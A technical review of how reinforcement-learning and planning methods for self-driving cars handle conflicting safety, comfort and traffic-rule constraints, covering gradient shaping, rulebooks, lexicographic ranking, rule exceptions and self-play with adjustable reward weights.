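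Comfort and safety constraints can also conflict. A car doing 14 m/s that detects a pedestrian 20 m ahead has to brake at 4.9 m/s² to stop in time, which is above a comfort limit of 3 m/s². *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) tested this kind of conflict on policies that copy an expert controller. The expert hit pedestrians in 18% of cases. A policy with only the acceleration limit hit them in 31%, because it could not brake hard enough. Adding a pedestrian constraint with equal weight reduced this to 14%, but the policy fully met neither constraint. A policy that ranked the constraints had no collisions.

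### Measuring conflict with gradients

When the limits are feasible, the difficulty lies in the training updates. The gradient $g_i$ of an expected cost shows how that cost changes with each parameter of the policy network, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction to lower the cost. The cosine of the angle between two gradients measures how well the constraints agree:

$$\cos(g_i, g_j) = \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_j\rVert}$$

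Yao and colleagues use it to define three types of constraint pairs, with thresholds $\sigma$, $\eta$ and $\kappa$ that the designer chooses:

| Type | Cosine | Effect of a step that lowers one cost |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | At most $-\sigma$ | Raises the other cost |
| Independent | Between $-\eta$ and $\eta$ | Hardly changes the other cost |
| Redundant | At least $\kappa$ | Lowers the other cost too |

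Whether two constraints conflict or are redundant depends on the current policy as well as on the rules. Suppose a car has a minimum speed of 24 m/s and a limit on fuel use per kilometre, and that its fuel use per kilometre is lowest at about 17 m/s. At 20 m/s the constraints conflict, because driving faster brings the car closer to the minimum speed but uses more fuel per kilometre. At 12 m/s they are redundant, because speeding up helps with both.

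Suppose two constraints conflict while training a policy with only two parameters. The distance cost falls fastest in the direction (1, 0), and the minimum-speed cost falls fastest in the direction (−0.8, 0.6). Both directions have length 1, so their cosine is their dot product, 1 × (−0.8) + 0 × 0.6 = −0.8. A small step along (1, 0) improves the distance constraint by 1 unit but worsens the speed constraint by 0.8. The sum of the two directions is (0.2, 0.6), which improves each constraint by only 0.2. Random variation between simulated drives can easily hide this improvement.

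Unequal multipliers can remove even this gain. If the multiplier on distance is more than 1.25 times the one on speed, the combined update worsens the speed constraint. The speed multiplier then rises until the update worsens the distance constraint instead, and the policy can alternate between violating the two constraints.

Redundant constraints cause the opposite problem. Suppose the costs for a short gap and a short time to collision fall fastest along (1, 0) and (0.96, 0.28). The cosine between these directions is 0.96, and their sum has a length of 1.98, almost twice that of either one. If the reward pushes the policy along (−1.5, 0), it outweighs the first constraint alone by 0.5, but the two constraints together outweigh it by 0.46 along the first axis. The policy then becomes more cautious than either limit requires.

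In principle, the multipliers correct this by falling once the costs are within their limits. But they also rise together, so with a step size of 0.1 and an excess of 4.5, one constraint adds 0.45 to the total weight on the danger, while two copies add 0.9. Yao and colleagues note that adding all the gradients should eventually lead to the best policy, but causes problems while the policy is still learning from its own drives.

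### Four ways to combine the gradients

Each method here multiplies every constraint's gradient by its Lagrange multiplier. They differ in which gradients they then use:

- **Add all.** Every constraint contributes to every update.
- **Pick one at random.** Each update uses one constraint, and all have the same chance.
- **Take the worst violated.** Each update uses the constraint that is furthest above its limit.
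- **Gradient shaping.** The program first drops gradients that clash with or duplicate others, then picks one of the rest at random.

Gradient shaping, the method that Yao and colleagues propose, works as follows:

1. Put the $N$ constraints in random order.
2. Start a candidate set with the first constraint's gradient.
3. Go through the others in order. Add a gradient only if its cosine with every gradient already in the set lies between $-\sigma$ and $\kappa$.
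4. Pick one gradient from the set at random.
5. Multiply it by the size of the set divided by $N$, and combine it with the reward gradient to update the policy.

Suppose a third constraint, keeping right, has the direction (0, 1) and joins the two distance constraints. Both thresholds are 0.5, and the random order is time to collision, keeping right, gap. The program first adds time to collision to the set. It also adds keeping right, which has a cosine of 0.28 with time to collision. It drops the gap constraint because its cosine with time to collision is 0.96. The program then picks one of the two remaining gradients and multiplies it by 2/3.

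Gradient shaping corrects the double counting of the two distance constraints. Over many updates, they together get the same weight as keeping right. If the program picked one of the three constraints at random, the two would get twice as much weight as keeping right.

This method helps less when constraints conflict. With only the distance and minimum-speed constraints, whichever comes first excludes the other, so each update helps one and harms the other. Over many updates, the average direction is the same as if the program had added both gradients. The benefit has to come from the randomness, which can move the policy away from a point where the summed gradients nearly cancel.

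Yao and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the average size of the constraint gradient during training. A small gradient means the policy has settled. One part of the bound shrinks as training goes on, another grows with the number of constraints dropped per update, and a third grows with the learning rate. The last two don't disappear with more training, so the policy may settle near a stable point rather than at one.

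The part of the bound that accounts for dropped constraints is large. If the program drops one constraint per update on average, this part alone equals the largest squared gradient that the proof assumes possible, so the bound adds no information. The proof also leaves out the reward and assumes that a feasible policy exists, so it doesn't apply when the limits are infeasible.

### What gradient shaping achieved

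Yao and colleagues tested the four methods on simulated robots (a point, a ball, a small car and a drone) with no road traffic. The robots followed a circle or travelled to a goal. One cost applied to crossing a boundary or hitting an obstacle, and another to high speed. The harder tasks added a cost for low speed.

These are the results for the car on the circle with all three costs, averaged over four training algorithms. The last column shows the highest of the three costs relative to its limit, so a value above 1 means a violation:

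| Method | Reward | Highest cost relative to limit |
|---|---|---|
| Add all | 22 | 2.94 |
| Pick one at random | 213 | 1.44 |
| Take the worst violated | 5 | 2.73 |
| Gradient shaping | 197 | 0.72 |

Adding all the gradients and taking the worst violation both earned little reward and had costs far above the limit. Picking at random earned the most reward but exceeded the cost limit. Gradient shaping earned 7% less and stayed within the limit on average, although its cost was 1.18 with SAC, one of the four algorithms.

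With only the boundary and high-speed costs, which tend to be redundant, adding all the gradients made the car overly cautious, as expected. Under PPO, this method gave a reward of 137 and used 61% of the cost limit, while gradient shaping gave a reward of 221 and exceeded the limit by 4%.

The method worked less well on the task of driving to a goal, where adding the low-speed cost reduced the car's reward from 31 to 2, even with gradient shaping.

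In another test, gradient shaping performed consistently as the researchers added more constraints. But the new constraints had speed thresholds and boundaries similar to those of the existing ones, so many were probably near-duplicates, which the method is designed to drop. Traffic law would be a harder test, because rules on distance, lanes and speed differ more from one another.

### Looking for a step that satisfies every limit

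A program can also keep the gradients of all the constraints and use them to calculate a step that satisfies every constraint. According to *CORMA* (2026), the SDAC algorithm does this by projecting an unsafe policy into the set of feasible ones.

In the two-parameter example, the shortest step that lowers both the distance cost and the minimum-speed cost by one unit is (1, 3). It is 3.2 times as long as the step that either constraint would need alone. If the cosine between the two gradients were −0.99, the step would be 14 times as long, and with a cosine of −1 no step would lower both costs.

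Gradients describe the costs accurately only close to the current policy, so a long step is unreliable. Even when the gradients of two costs are exactly opposed, a very different policy might satisfy both limits. But if no feasible policy exists, the projection has no solution.

### Suppressing the reward when danger rises

The reward can conflict with the constraints too. Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications*, reduce the weight on the reward as the predicted danger grows. Their method, objective suppression, scores each action by

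$$e^{-\kappa \sum_i Q_i}\; Q_R \;-\; \sum_i w_i\, Q_i^2$$

Here $Q_R$ is the expected future reward, $Q_i$ is the expected future cost of danger $i$, and $w_i$ is a fixed weight. The setting $\kappa$ controls how quickly the reward's weight falls as the predicted costs rise, and is unrelated to the threshold in gradient shaping. With $\kappa = 1$, the reward keeps 90% of its weight if the predicted costs add up to 0.1, but only 14% if they add up to 2.

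The researchers combined this with Recovery RL, an older method in which a second policy takes over when the predicted danger is too high. They tested it in Safe Bench, a set of driving scenarios in CARLA with constraints on collisions and leaving the lane:

| Method | Reward for progress | Collisions | Lane violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalties | 159 | 0.55 | 63.0 |
| Recovery RL | 125 | 0.24 | 33.4 |
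| Recovery RL with objective suppression | 83 | 0.08 | 13.0 |

Compared with Recovery RL alone, collisions fell by two thirds and lane violations by 61%. Reward also fell by a third, though the paper describes this loss as small. The car made less progress and so had fewer chances to break a rule. Per point of reward, collisions fell by about half and lane violations by 41%. Each method had only three training runs, and Recovery RL's results varied widely between them.

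Zhou and colleagues also tested the method on recordings from thousands of miles of real driving, where it reduced the collision rate by 2% and harsh braking by 38% compared with Recovery RL. They then used it on a fleet of real vehicles and report that performance matched the simulation, but they give no figures.

Objective suppression addresses conflicts between reward and safety, but when two safety goals conflict, the fixed weights $w_i$ still decide between them. This happened in an experiment with a four-legged robot that had to avoid obstacles without collapsing. Under Recovery RL, a high weight on staying upright made the robot ignore obstacles, and a low weight made it collapse in front of them. With objective suppression at $\kappa = 1$, average collisions fell from 6.5 to 2.9, but the share of runs that ended in a collapse rose from 42% to 54%.

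If no safe action exists, the method mostly ignores the reward and reduces the weighted danger. That is a reasonable emergency response, but it doesn't make the constraints feasible or show the designer that they are infeasible.

### Updates that improve both reward and safety

Another approach is to change the direction of the update so that neither reward nor safety gets worse. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Harmonic Gradient for Safe and Efficient Autonomous Driving*, start from the ordinary update $\hat g$, the weighted sum of the reward and safety directions. They then search nearby for the update $h$ whose smaller improvement is as large as possible:

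$$\max_{h}\; \min\left(g_r \cdot h,\; g_c \cdot h\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert h - \hat g\rVert \le \rho\,\lVert \hat g\rVert$$

In this version of the formula, $g_r$ is the direction that raises the reward fastest, and $g_c$ is the direction that lowers the safety cost fastest. The setting $\rho$ limits how far the new update may differ from the ordinary one, and the researchers set it to 0.9.

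Suppose that $g_r$ is (2, 0) and $g_c$ is (−0.8, 0.6). The table compares the harmonic update with simple addition and with gradient projection, which removes from each direction the part that opposes the other:

| Update | Direction | Change in reward | Change in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add both | (1.20, 0.60) | +2.4 | −0.6 |
| Project, then add | (0.72, 1.56) | +1.4 | +0.4 |
| Harmonic | (0.30, 1.41) | +0.6 | +0.6 |

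Adding the gradients makes the car less safe because the reward's gradient is larger. Both alternatives improve safety but increase the reward more slowly.

Zhang and colleagues trained a car to follow traffic, change lanes and overtake on simulated multi-lane roads. In 50 new scenarios covering 600 km, it had no collisions. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since a car that averages one collision every 200 km would have a 5% chance of completing 600 km without one. During training, the car also collided less and reached its destination more often than a car trained with the same basic algorithm but no harmonic update. The study did not compare the method with Lagrange multipliers or gradient projection.

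The method combines following distance, space around the car and distance from the road edge into one safety cost, so it can't resolve a conflict among them. It also doesn't solve infeasibility, because no policy can meet the paper's limit of zero on the total safety cost when the formula for the road edge gives a positive cost at any distance. Training still works because the weight on safety is fixed at 1, so it can't keep rising.

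Hao and colleagues use gradient projection, and combine the constraints in a way that largely avoids double counting. If $g_i^+$ is the size of violation $i$, the combined violation of $m$ constraints is

$$H = \frac{1}{\vartheta}\,\log\frac{1 + \sum_i e^{\vartheta g_i^+}}{m+1}$$

For a large $\vartheta$, this is close to the largest single violation. With two constraints and $\vartheta = 10$, one violation of size 1 gives 0.89, and two such violations give 0.96 rather than double. The constraints still need a common scale, as they do for robustness.

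In a simulated emergency-braking task, their policy stayed feasible in every tested state and performed, on average, within 1.05% of the best possible. They prove that each update improves both reward and safety when the two conflict, but the proof requires exact gradients, which training on sampled drives doesn't provide.

### Adding requirements in stages

A designer can also reduce conflicts during training by introducing the requirements one at a time, so that the policy first learns basic control and then refines it. Staged training can't make infeasible limits feasible, because the last stage includes every requirement.

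Sabaa and Emam (2026), in *Closing the Regenerative-Energy Gap in Learned Path Following*, trained a simulated electric car in five phases. It learned to control its speed on a straight road, then to follow an S-shaped curve, then to refine both skills, then to recover from disturbances, and finally to save energy. They compared the full schedule with three shorter ones, each with 200,000 training steps:

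| Phases used | Energy | Typical distance from the path |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 26.89 kJ | 0.379 m |
| Curve only | 58.10 kJ | 0.332 m |
| Curve and refinement | 47.51 kJ | 0.312 m |
| Refinement only | 63.65 kJ | 0.323 m |

The car trained on the full schedule used less than half as much energy as the one trained on the refinement phase alone, which the paper calls "no curriculum". But the weight on energy was zero until the last phase, so none of the shorter schedules trained the car to save energy. The comparison mainly shows that a car uses less energy when its reward includes a term for energy use. To measure the effect of staging, the researchers would need to train a car on all the reward terms from the start.

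With the energy saving, the car also strayed 17% further from the path than after refinement alone, perhaps because the last phase lowered the weight on staying close to the path from 1.5 to 1.0. The car drove at up to 8 m/s on a 52 m curve without traffic, so saving energy never conflicted with keeping a safe distance.

Saleem and Kim (2026), in *CORAL*, provide a better test of staging. They trained a car in CARLA's city streets, and over five stages they lengthened the routes, tightened the rules and changed the weights in the reward:

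| | First stage | Last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Route length | 10–20 m | 100–150 m |
| Time allowed in the opposite lane | 6 s | 0.7 s |
| Weight on progress | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Weight on following the route | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Weight on a suitable speed | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Weight on smooth driving | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Weight on obeying traffic lights | 0 | 1.00 |

For comparison, they trained cars with the final weights, the final routes and rules, or both from the beginning. All four cars then drove the same 100 long routes:

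| Training | Reached the goal | Average share of route completed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and routes in stages | 99% | 96% |
| Only weights in stages | 90% | 90% |
| Only routes in stages | 72% | 90% |
| No stages | 55% | 87% |

Here the car trained without stages faced every requirement throughout, so the comparison does measure the effect of staging. Changing the weights gradually helped more than lengthening the routes. However, each result comes from a single training run. There were also no other vehicles or pedestrians, so the policy never had to balance making progress against keeping a safe distance.

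The fully trained car could also reach its goal without obeying traffic laws. In tests across eight simulated towns, it ran 347 of the 986 red lights it encountered, even though traffic lights had one of the highest weights in the last stage.

The reward formula probably explains this. Running a red light carries a penalty of 8 points, while reaching the goal on a 100 m route earns 1,040. With 20 steps a second and a discount factor of 0.99, waiting ten seconds at a light reduces the present value of that bonus by 87%. The car also earns points for stopping correctly, but these evidently did not always make up for the delay. Introducing the traffic-light rule gradually could not fix this, because the final reward formula still made it worthwhile to run many red lights.

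## Deciding which rule gives way

A delivery van has stopped in the ego vehicle's lane, on a street with a 30 km/h limit and a solid line down the middle. The only way past is across the line, and a car is approaching in the other lane. If the ego vehicle stays behind the van, it never arrives. Any other choice breaks a traffic rule. Passing takes 40 m of road, or 4.8 seconds at 30 km/h and 3.6 seconds at 40 km/h. The other numbers in this table are invented:

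| Option | Collision | Right of way | Time over the line | Speeding | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the van | No | Kept | 0 s | 0 km/h | 0 ml |
| Pass too close and clip the van | Yes | Kept | 3.0 s | 0 km/h | 10 ml |
| Pass at once, so the other car has to brake | No | Broken | 4.8 s | 0 km/h | 5 ml |
| Let the other car go by, pass at 40 km/h | No | Kept | 3.6 s | 10 km/h | 13 ml |
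| Let the other car go by, pass at 30 km/h | No | Kept | 4.8 s | 0 km/h | 10 ml |

Most drivers would choose the last option, and a weighted sum of penalties can produce that choice. Suppose the penalty is 100 points for a collision, 10 for taking the right of way, 1 for each second over the line, 0.2 for each km/h of speeding and 0.1 for each millilitre of fuel. The last option then adds up to 5.8 points and passing at 40 km/h to 6.9. But the car passes only if the penalty for failing to arrive is more than 5.8 points. If the designer lowers the weight on speeding to 0.05, passing at 40 km/h adds up to only 5.4 points and the car speeds.

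Limits on the average time spent across the line work badly here. With a limit of zero, no policy can comply and still get past a stopped van. With a limit of one second per drive, the result depends on how common stopped vans are. If a van blocks one drive in ten, passing it legally adds 0.48 seconds to the average, and the policy can use the remaining 0.52 seconds to cross lines and overtake cyclists.

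With a ranking, the car compares the options on the most important rule and uses the next rule only to break a tie. If the order is collision, right of way, line crossing, speed limit and fuel, staying behind the van wins, because it breaks none of them. The designer therefore has to rank arriving as well, for example just above line crossing. The collision rule then removes the second option, right of way removes the third, and the need to arrive removes the first. Of the two that remain, passing at 40 km/h wins because it spends 1.2 seconds less over the line, and the speed limit is never considered.

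### Rulebooks

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, described how the self-driving company nuTonomy ranked its rules. Each rule $r$ gives every possible outcome a number, which is zero if the outcome complies and grows with the violation. A rulebook is a set of such rules with a partial order, meaning that the designer can leave some pairs unranked. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if

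$$\text{for every rule } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ there is a higher-ranked rule } r' \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

In words, an outcome may do worse on one rule only if it does better on a more important one.

Suppose the lane is wide enough for the car to pass the van without touching the line. One path stays in the lane but passes very close to the van, and another crosses the line and leaves plenty of room. If the rulebook doesn't rank clearance against lane keeping, neither path ranks above the other. Leaving that priority open is useful in a shared specification, because a country or manufacturer can set it later. But a planner has to choose one path, so developers add priorities until the order is complete. In nuTonomy's tests, the car crossed the line when clearance had priority and stayed in its lane when lane keeping did.

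Developers can still use weights in a rulebook by merging rules of equal rank into a weighted sum. Adding a new rule at the bottom of the ranking leaves earlier decisions intact, but adding one higher up can reverse them.

### Planning the smallest violation

Minimum-violation planning searches for the path that breaks the rules least. Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, used a blocked right-hand lane as their example. Their planner considers only paths that reach the goal and picks the one with the smallest ranked violation, choosing the fastest if several tie. It measures a violation by how much time would have to be removed from the drive for the rest to comply, so passing the van at 30 km/h counts as 4.8 seconds.

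In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) address the problem that made the car speed past the van. Under a strict ranking, a plan with violations of 3.005 and 100 beats one with violations of 3.006 and 2, because the second numbers count only if the first are equal. They sort each violation into one of a few levels. If every line crossing of up to five seconds is on the same level, the two ways of passing the van tie, so the planner compares them on the speed limit and chooses 30 km/h.

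Their own example is a broken-down vehicle, with collisions ranked first, progress second and lane keeping third:

| Path | Collision level | Lack-of-progress level | Lane level | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes but does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Gets furthest but does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in the lane with little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
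| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The score is 32 times the collision level, plus 4 times the progress level, plus the lane level. The lane level never exceeds 3, so it can't outweigh one level of progress, and the two together can't outweigh a collision. With a limited number of levels, a strict ranking can be written as a weighted sum with widely spaced weights, which an ordinary optimizer can handle.

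Small differences can still decide the outcome at the boundary between two levels. If one level ends at five seconds, crossings of 4.9 and 5.1 seconds fall on different levels, and the 0.2-second difference overrides every lower rule. Using more levels matches the exact ranking more closely but brings back its sensitivity to small differences.

Which rule gives way also depends on how the program measures a violation. Standard robustness records only the largest deviation from the lane, so a car that returns after passing the van scores the same as one that stays out of its lane. Halder and colleagues measure the duration of the violation as well as its size, so the car that returns scores better.

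In a test of 12 ranked rules on 1,750 traffic scenarios, optimizing the rules one after another failed to find a path in 51% of the scenarios and took 4.9 seconds on average in the others. Optimizing the combined score took 0.38 seconds, which is still too slow because the planner is meant to produce a new path every 0.2 seconds.

A ranking of rules that works well in one scene can leave the car stuck in another. In one scene, the car left its lane to let an ambulance pass and then returned, because making way ranked above lane keeping. But the same ranking puts lane keeping above staying on schedule, the reverse of the order in the breakdown example, so a car using it would wait behind the broken-down vehicle.

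### Training a policy on a ranking

Lexicographic reinforcement learning applies a ranking to whole policies. A lower objective may improve only where the higher ones do not suffer, or suffer no more than a stated tolerance. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines this by narrowing down the set of policies. Start with the set $\Pi_0$ of all policies, number the objectives from the most important down, and let $J_i$ be the expected return on objective $i$. Then

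$$\Pi_i = \Big\{\pi \in \Pi_{i-1} \;:\; \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_{i-1}} J_i(\pi') - J_i(\pi) \le \epsilon_i \Big\}$$

Each step keeps the policies within $\epsilon_i$ of the best remaining one. For the van, a tolerance of 1.5 seconds on line crossing keeps both ways of passing, since they differ by 1.2 seconds. The speed limit step then removes the faster one.

Learning such a policy is harder than defining it. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the Bellman equation, on which Q-learning's update rule is based, does not apply to ranked objectives. The few earlier methods were therefore rules of thumb without guarantees, and some failed to reach the goal. One difficulty is that a tolerance covers the whole drive. A car that has used up its tolerance for line crossing at one van should act differently at the next,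 even though the scene looks the same. Tercan and Prabhu propose fixes and a method that optimizes the policy directly, which they say has the potential to solve these problems.

The planner's score can't be used directly as a reward at each step either, because it ranks complete paths. If the score is summed over steps, 32 steps at the lowest lane level add the same penalty as one step at the collision level, so the total no longer preserves the ranking.

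### One value estimate per rule

Huang and colleagues replace the learned actor with a conventional planner that proposes paths for the next two seconds. They train a separate critic for each rule, using a reward based mainly on the rule's robustness. Each critic estimates how well the car will comply with its rule after those two seconds, and the planner subtracts this estimate from the cost of each path.

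They chose three German rules and ranked them in this order:

1. Keep a safe distance (R_G1).
2. Stay in the rightmost lane at a no-overtaking sign (R_I6).
3. Do not drive faster than the traffic to the left (R_I2).

The planner adds up the critics' estimates with weights that the designer chooses, so it does not strictly enforce the ranking. A large enough gain on the third rule can outweigh a loss on the first. Each critic's reward also includes progress, with a weight of 8 compared with 10 for robustness. If all three critics have equal weight, the planner counts progress three times.

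Training the critics separately means a designer doesn't have to tune weights between rules beforehand and can add or remove a critic later. Each rule took 20,000 training steps.

The researchers inserted a no-overtaking sign into each of 100 highD motorway recordings. In the example they show, a planner that checks only current robustness began to avoid the left-hand lane 50 m before the sign, while the critic's estimate began to fall at about 70 m. At 30 m/s, the extra 20 m gives the car 0.7 seconds, which helps little when overtaking takes 20 seconds. The critic could observe signs from 100 m away and the simpler planner from only 50 m, so the longer range may explain the whole gain.

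For the safe-distance rule, the critic marked larger areas behind other vehicles as risky. Its estimates for the third rule were unstable, probably because that rule depends on several other drivers. The study reports no violation rates. It also examines each rule on its own, so it doesn't show what the car does when two of them conflict.

### When breaking a rule is the expected behavior

Researchers have used the van scene as a training task. For a master's thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Reinforcement Learning for Controlled Traffic Rule Exceptions*, Qin (2023) trained a car to pass obstacles in CARLA. Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024) published the work as a paper, *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*. They note that German rules generally forbid crossing a solid line but allow it in some situations, such as when something blocks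 the lane.

The policy takes a top-down view of the road as input and chooses how far to move sideways, and a simple controller steers the car along that path. The three rules are to avoid collisions, stay in the lane and stay on the road. Near the obstacle, the program cuts the penalties for leaving the lane or the road to a tenth of their usual size. In the thesis, a car that drives 20 m while 3.5 m to the side of its path loses 7 points near the obstacle instead of the usual 70, which would outweigh the 60 it earns for finishing in the right lane.

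This is a weighted sum whose weights change with the situation, although the researchers call it a rulebook. Other terms can still outweigh a finite penalty for collisions.

The experiments used 1,000 scenes, each with an object blocking an 80 m route, and 800 of them were for training. The thesis reports that the trained car completed more than 70% of its test drives. Most of that success came from letting the policy choose paths. Policies that controlled steering and acceleration directly almost never finished, with or without the exception. For the policy that chose paths, the exception sped up learning and improved the final result.

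In most failures, the car returned to its lane too early and hit the obstacle. In another case, it left the road and hit something at the roadside. The exception may have contributed to that crash, because it reduces the penalty for leaving the road as well as for crossing the line, and the car only needs to cross the line. A narrower exception would keep the full penalty for leaving the road.

The program also took the obstacle's position directly from the simulator. A real car would have to determine whether the van has stopped for good or is only waiting at a red light. If it mistook a waiting van for one that had stopped for good, it would cross a solid line to overtake a queue of traffic.

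### Ranking or weighing

Ranking the rules makes their priorities easy to read. Anyone can check whether right of way comes before the speed limit, but few would notice that lowering a weight from 0.2 to 0.05 makes the car speed past a van. A weight's effect can also vary from scene to scene. When Dagda and colleagues averaged their Highway Code scores, the penalty for failing to give way fell to a third of its size if two other rules applied. In a ranking, adding lower rules can't weaken a higher one.

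The argument against a strict ranking is that it lets the smallest gain on a higher rule outweigh any loss on a lower one. Suppose the top rule is to minimize the risk of a collision, and the risk is two in ten million if the car passes the van and one in ten million if it waits. A strict ranking would make the car wait indefinitely. Two plans almost never carry exactly the same risk, so the lower rules would hardly ever affect the choice.

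Tolerances and levels solve this by setting how much extra risk is acceptable for the sake of progress. Like weights, they make a trade-off, but in units a regulator can discuss. A sensible compromise is to rank a few broad groups of rules, publish the tolerance for each, and use weights only within a group.

### Who sets the order

Censi and colleagues argue that national and global regulations, not engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after public debate. Manufacturers would set the rest. In 2019, nuTonomy's software used about 15 rules. The researchers estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in a dozen ranked groups. Only the place of human safety, at the top, was undisputed.

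In one of their experiments, the planner registers two vehicles suddenly appearing 12 m ahead, one in each lane, and the car can't stop in time. With a single rule against collisions, the car swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more room to brake and hits the other vehicle at a lower speed. If the rulebook ranks avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault above avoiding those that others cause, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle there at a higher speed. A manufacturer has a financial interest in the ranking by fault, but the people in both vehicles would probably prefer the single rule.

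Public opinion is another possible source for the order of rules. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, starts from a default order of rule groups and swaps groups until the order agrees as closely as possible with people's judgments of example drives. It presents the resulting orders only as baselines, because different driving situations need different priorities. This method suits rules about comfort and courtesy better than legal rules, since many drivers would approve of speeding.

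Germany's 2021 amendment to its Road Traffic Act (StVG) requires the accident-avoidance system of a driverless car to give human life the highest priority, and forbids it to weigh lives by personal characteristics. The Act does not rank the ordinary traffic rules. If the car can continue only by breaking traffic law, it must bring itself to a safe state, typically by stopping, and propose a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who decides whether to allow it. Halder and colleagues recommend that a safety operator or a separate verification program approve any path that deliberately breaks a rule. In Germany, a driverless car behind the van may therefore cross the line on its own only if a legal exception covers the situation.

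## Letting users change the requirements after training

German law determines whether a driverless car may cross a lane line to pass a van, but users can choose some other requirements. When the car is behind a truck, one user may want to save fuel, while another may be late for a train. If training fixes the balance between fuel use and travel time, these users need different policies.

Training a separate policy for every combination of preferences takes too much compute. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, needed 24 hours on eight H200 graphics processors to train one compact policy that reads positions and speeds directly. Training a camera-based policy to copy it took another 36 hours. With five levels each of speed, fuel use, comfort and lane position, a developer would need 625 policies, and training the compact ones alone would take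 625 days on that machine.

Alternatively, a single policy can take the requirement as an extra input $z$ alongside the observed scene $s$, written $\pi(a \mid s, z)$. The input can hold the weights on the reward terms, a constraint limit such as the maximum litres of fuel per trip, or a risk level such as the share of worst drives that conditional value-at-risk averages over.

### Training one policy for many settings

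Nearly all the driving systems of this kind use weights, which their papers also call reward coefficients. Training works like this:

1. At the start of each simulated drive, the program draws a set of coefficients for each car at random from fixed ranges.
2. It adds these numbers to what that car's policy observes.
3. It calculates the car's reward with the car's own coefficients.
4. PPO updates one shared policy on the experience of all the cars.
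5. After training, the developer or the user fixes the coefficients, and the policy drives accordingly.

For car $n$ and reward terms $r_k$, the reward at each step is

$$r^{(n)}_t = \sum_k w^{(n)}_k\, r^{(n)}_{k,t}, \qquad w^{(n)}_k \sim \mathcal{U}\big(w^{\min}_k,\, w^{\max}_k\big)$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ means that every value in the range is equally likely. Without the second step, the policy would meet the same scene with different rewards and could learn only one compromise for all of them.

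This saves retraining, but it does not make the weights easier to use. In the truck scene with a column of cars alongside, the policy switches from tailgating to waiting at a weight of about 0.80. A user who raised the weight from 0.2 to 0.7 would notice no difference, but a slightly larger increase would make the car wait instead of tailgating.

### From Gigaflow to the systems of 2026

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy by self-play, in which copies of the same policy also control the surrounding traffic. The training covered 1.6 billion kilometres in their simulator, Gigaflow, and used no human driving data. They report an average of 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents.

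In self-play, random coefficients also serve to put different kinds of drivers on the road. Some put avoiding collisions above everything else and others hardly care, so the policy has to cope with both. *TerraTransfer* (2026) adopts this scheme and describes the result as a continuum of driver preferences.

Two other groups built on Gigaflow's design in 2026 besides Rowe's. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained on a detailed map of Tartu in Estonia, where they want to put the policy on the road. Yin and colleagues trained a camera-based policy called Alberti in their simulator Pictura. The three groups drew their coefficients from these ranges:

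| Penalty for | Sisask and colleagues | Yin and colleagues | Rowe and colleagues | Rowe's "careful driver" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0–1 | 0–3 | 0–3 | 3 |
| Leaving the road | 0–1 | 0–3 | 0–3 | 3 |
| Running a red light | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 1 |
| Harsh driving, per step | 0–0.01 | 0–0.1 | 0–0.05 | 0.05 |
| Speeding, per step | No penalty | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0 |

The last column holds the values that Rowe's group fixed after training. Sisask's group set all its penalties to their maximum for testing.

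A coefficient of zero does not have the same effect in all three systems. In the Tartu system, it removes the penalty for a crash, and the car may drive on afterwards. Yin's and Rowe's groups also subtract 0.1 points for each metre per second of speed in a crash, whatever the coefficient, so a crash at 10 m/s always loses at least one point. After a crash, they stop the car for the rest of the drive.

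Other systems have different adjustable numbers. The policy in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) takes ten, none of which concerns red lights or speeding. The paper fixes them in three combinations to produce three kinds of traffic for testing other policies.

A policy can take coefficients as inputs without being trained through self-play, and self-play is not clearly better. In *DriveZero*, policies that trained among up to ten copies of themselves scored about as well as those that trained as the only learning car.

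### What emerged and what broke

Some sensible driving appeared without any reward for it. Sisask and colleagues placed their car in the wrong lane before a turn, and in 127 of 128 cases it changed lanes before turning. In 63 scenes where two cars would have collided at constant speed, one always gave way. The Alberti policy slows down before blind corners. A comparison policy that receives the positions of hidden cars speeds up when the road behind the corner is empty, which a real car could not detect.

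The rules of priority did not emerge. In those 63 scenes, the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road 59% of the time. Hiding the line that marks who has to yield changed behavior in only one scene. At crossings, the car stopped for 39% of waiting pedestrians and drove across in front of 15% of those already walking.

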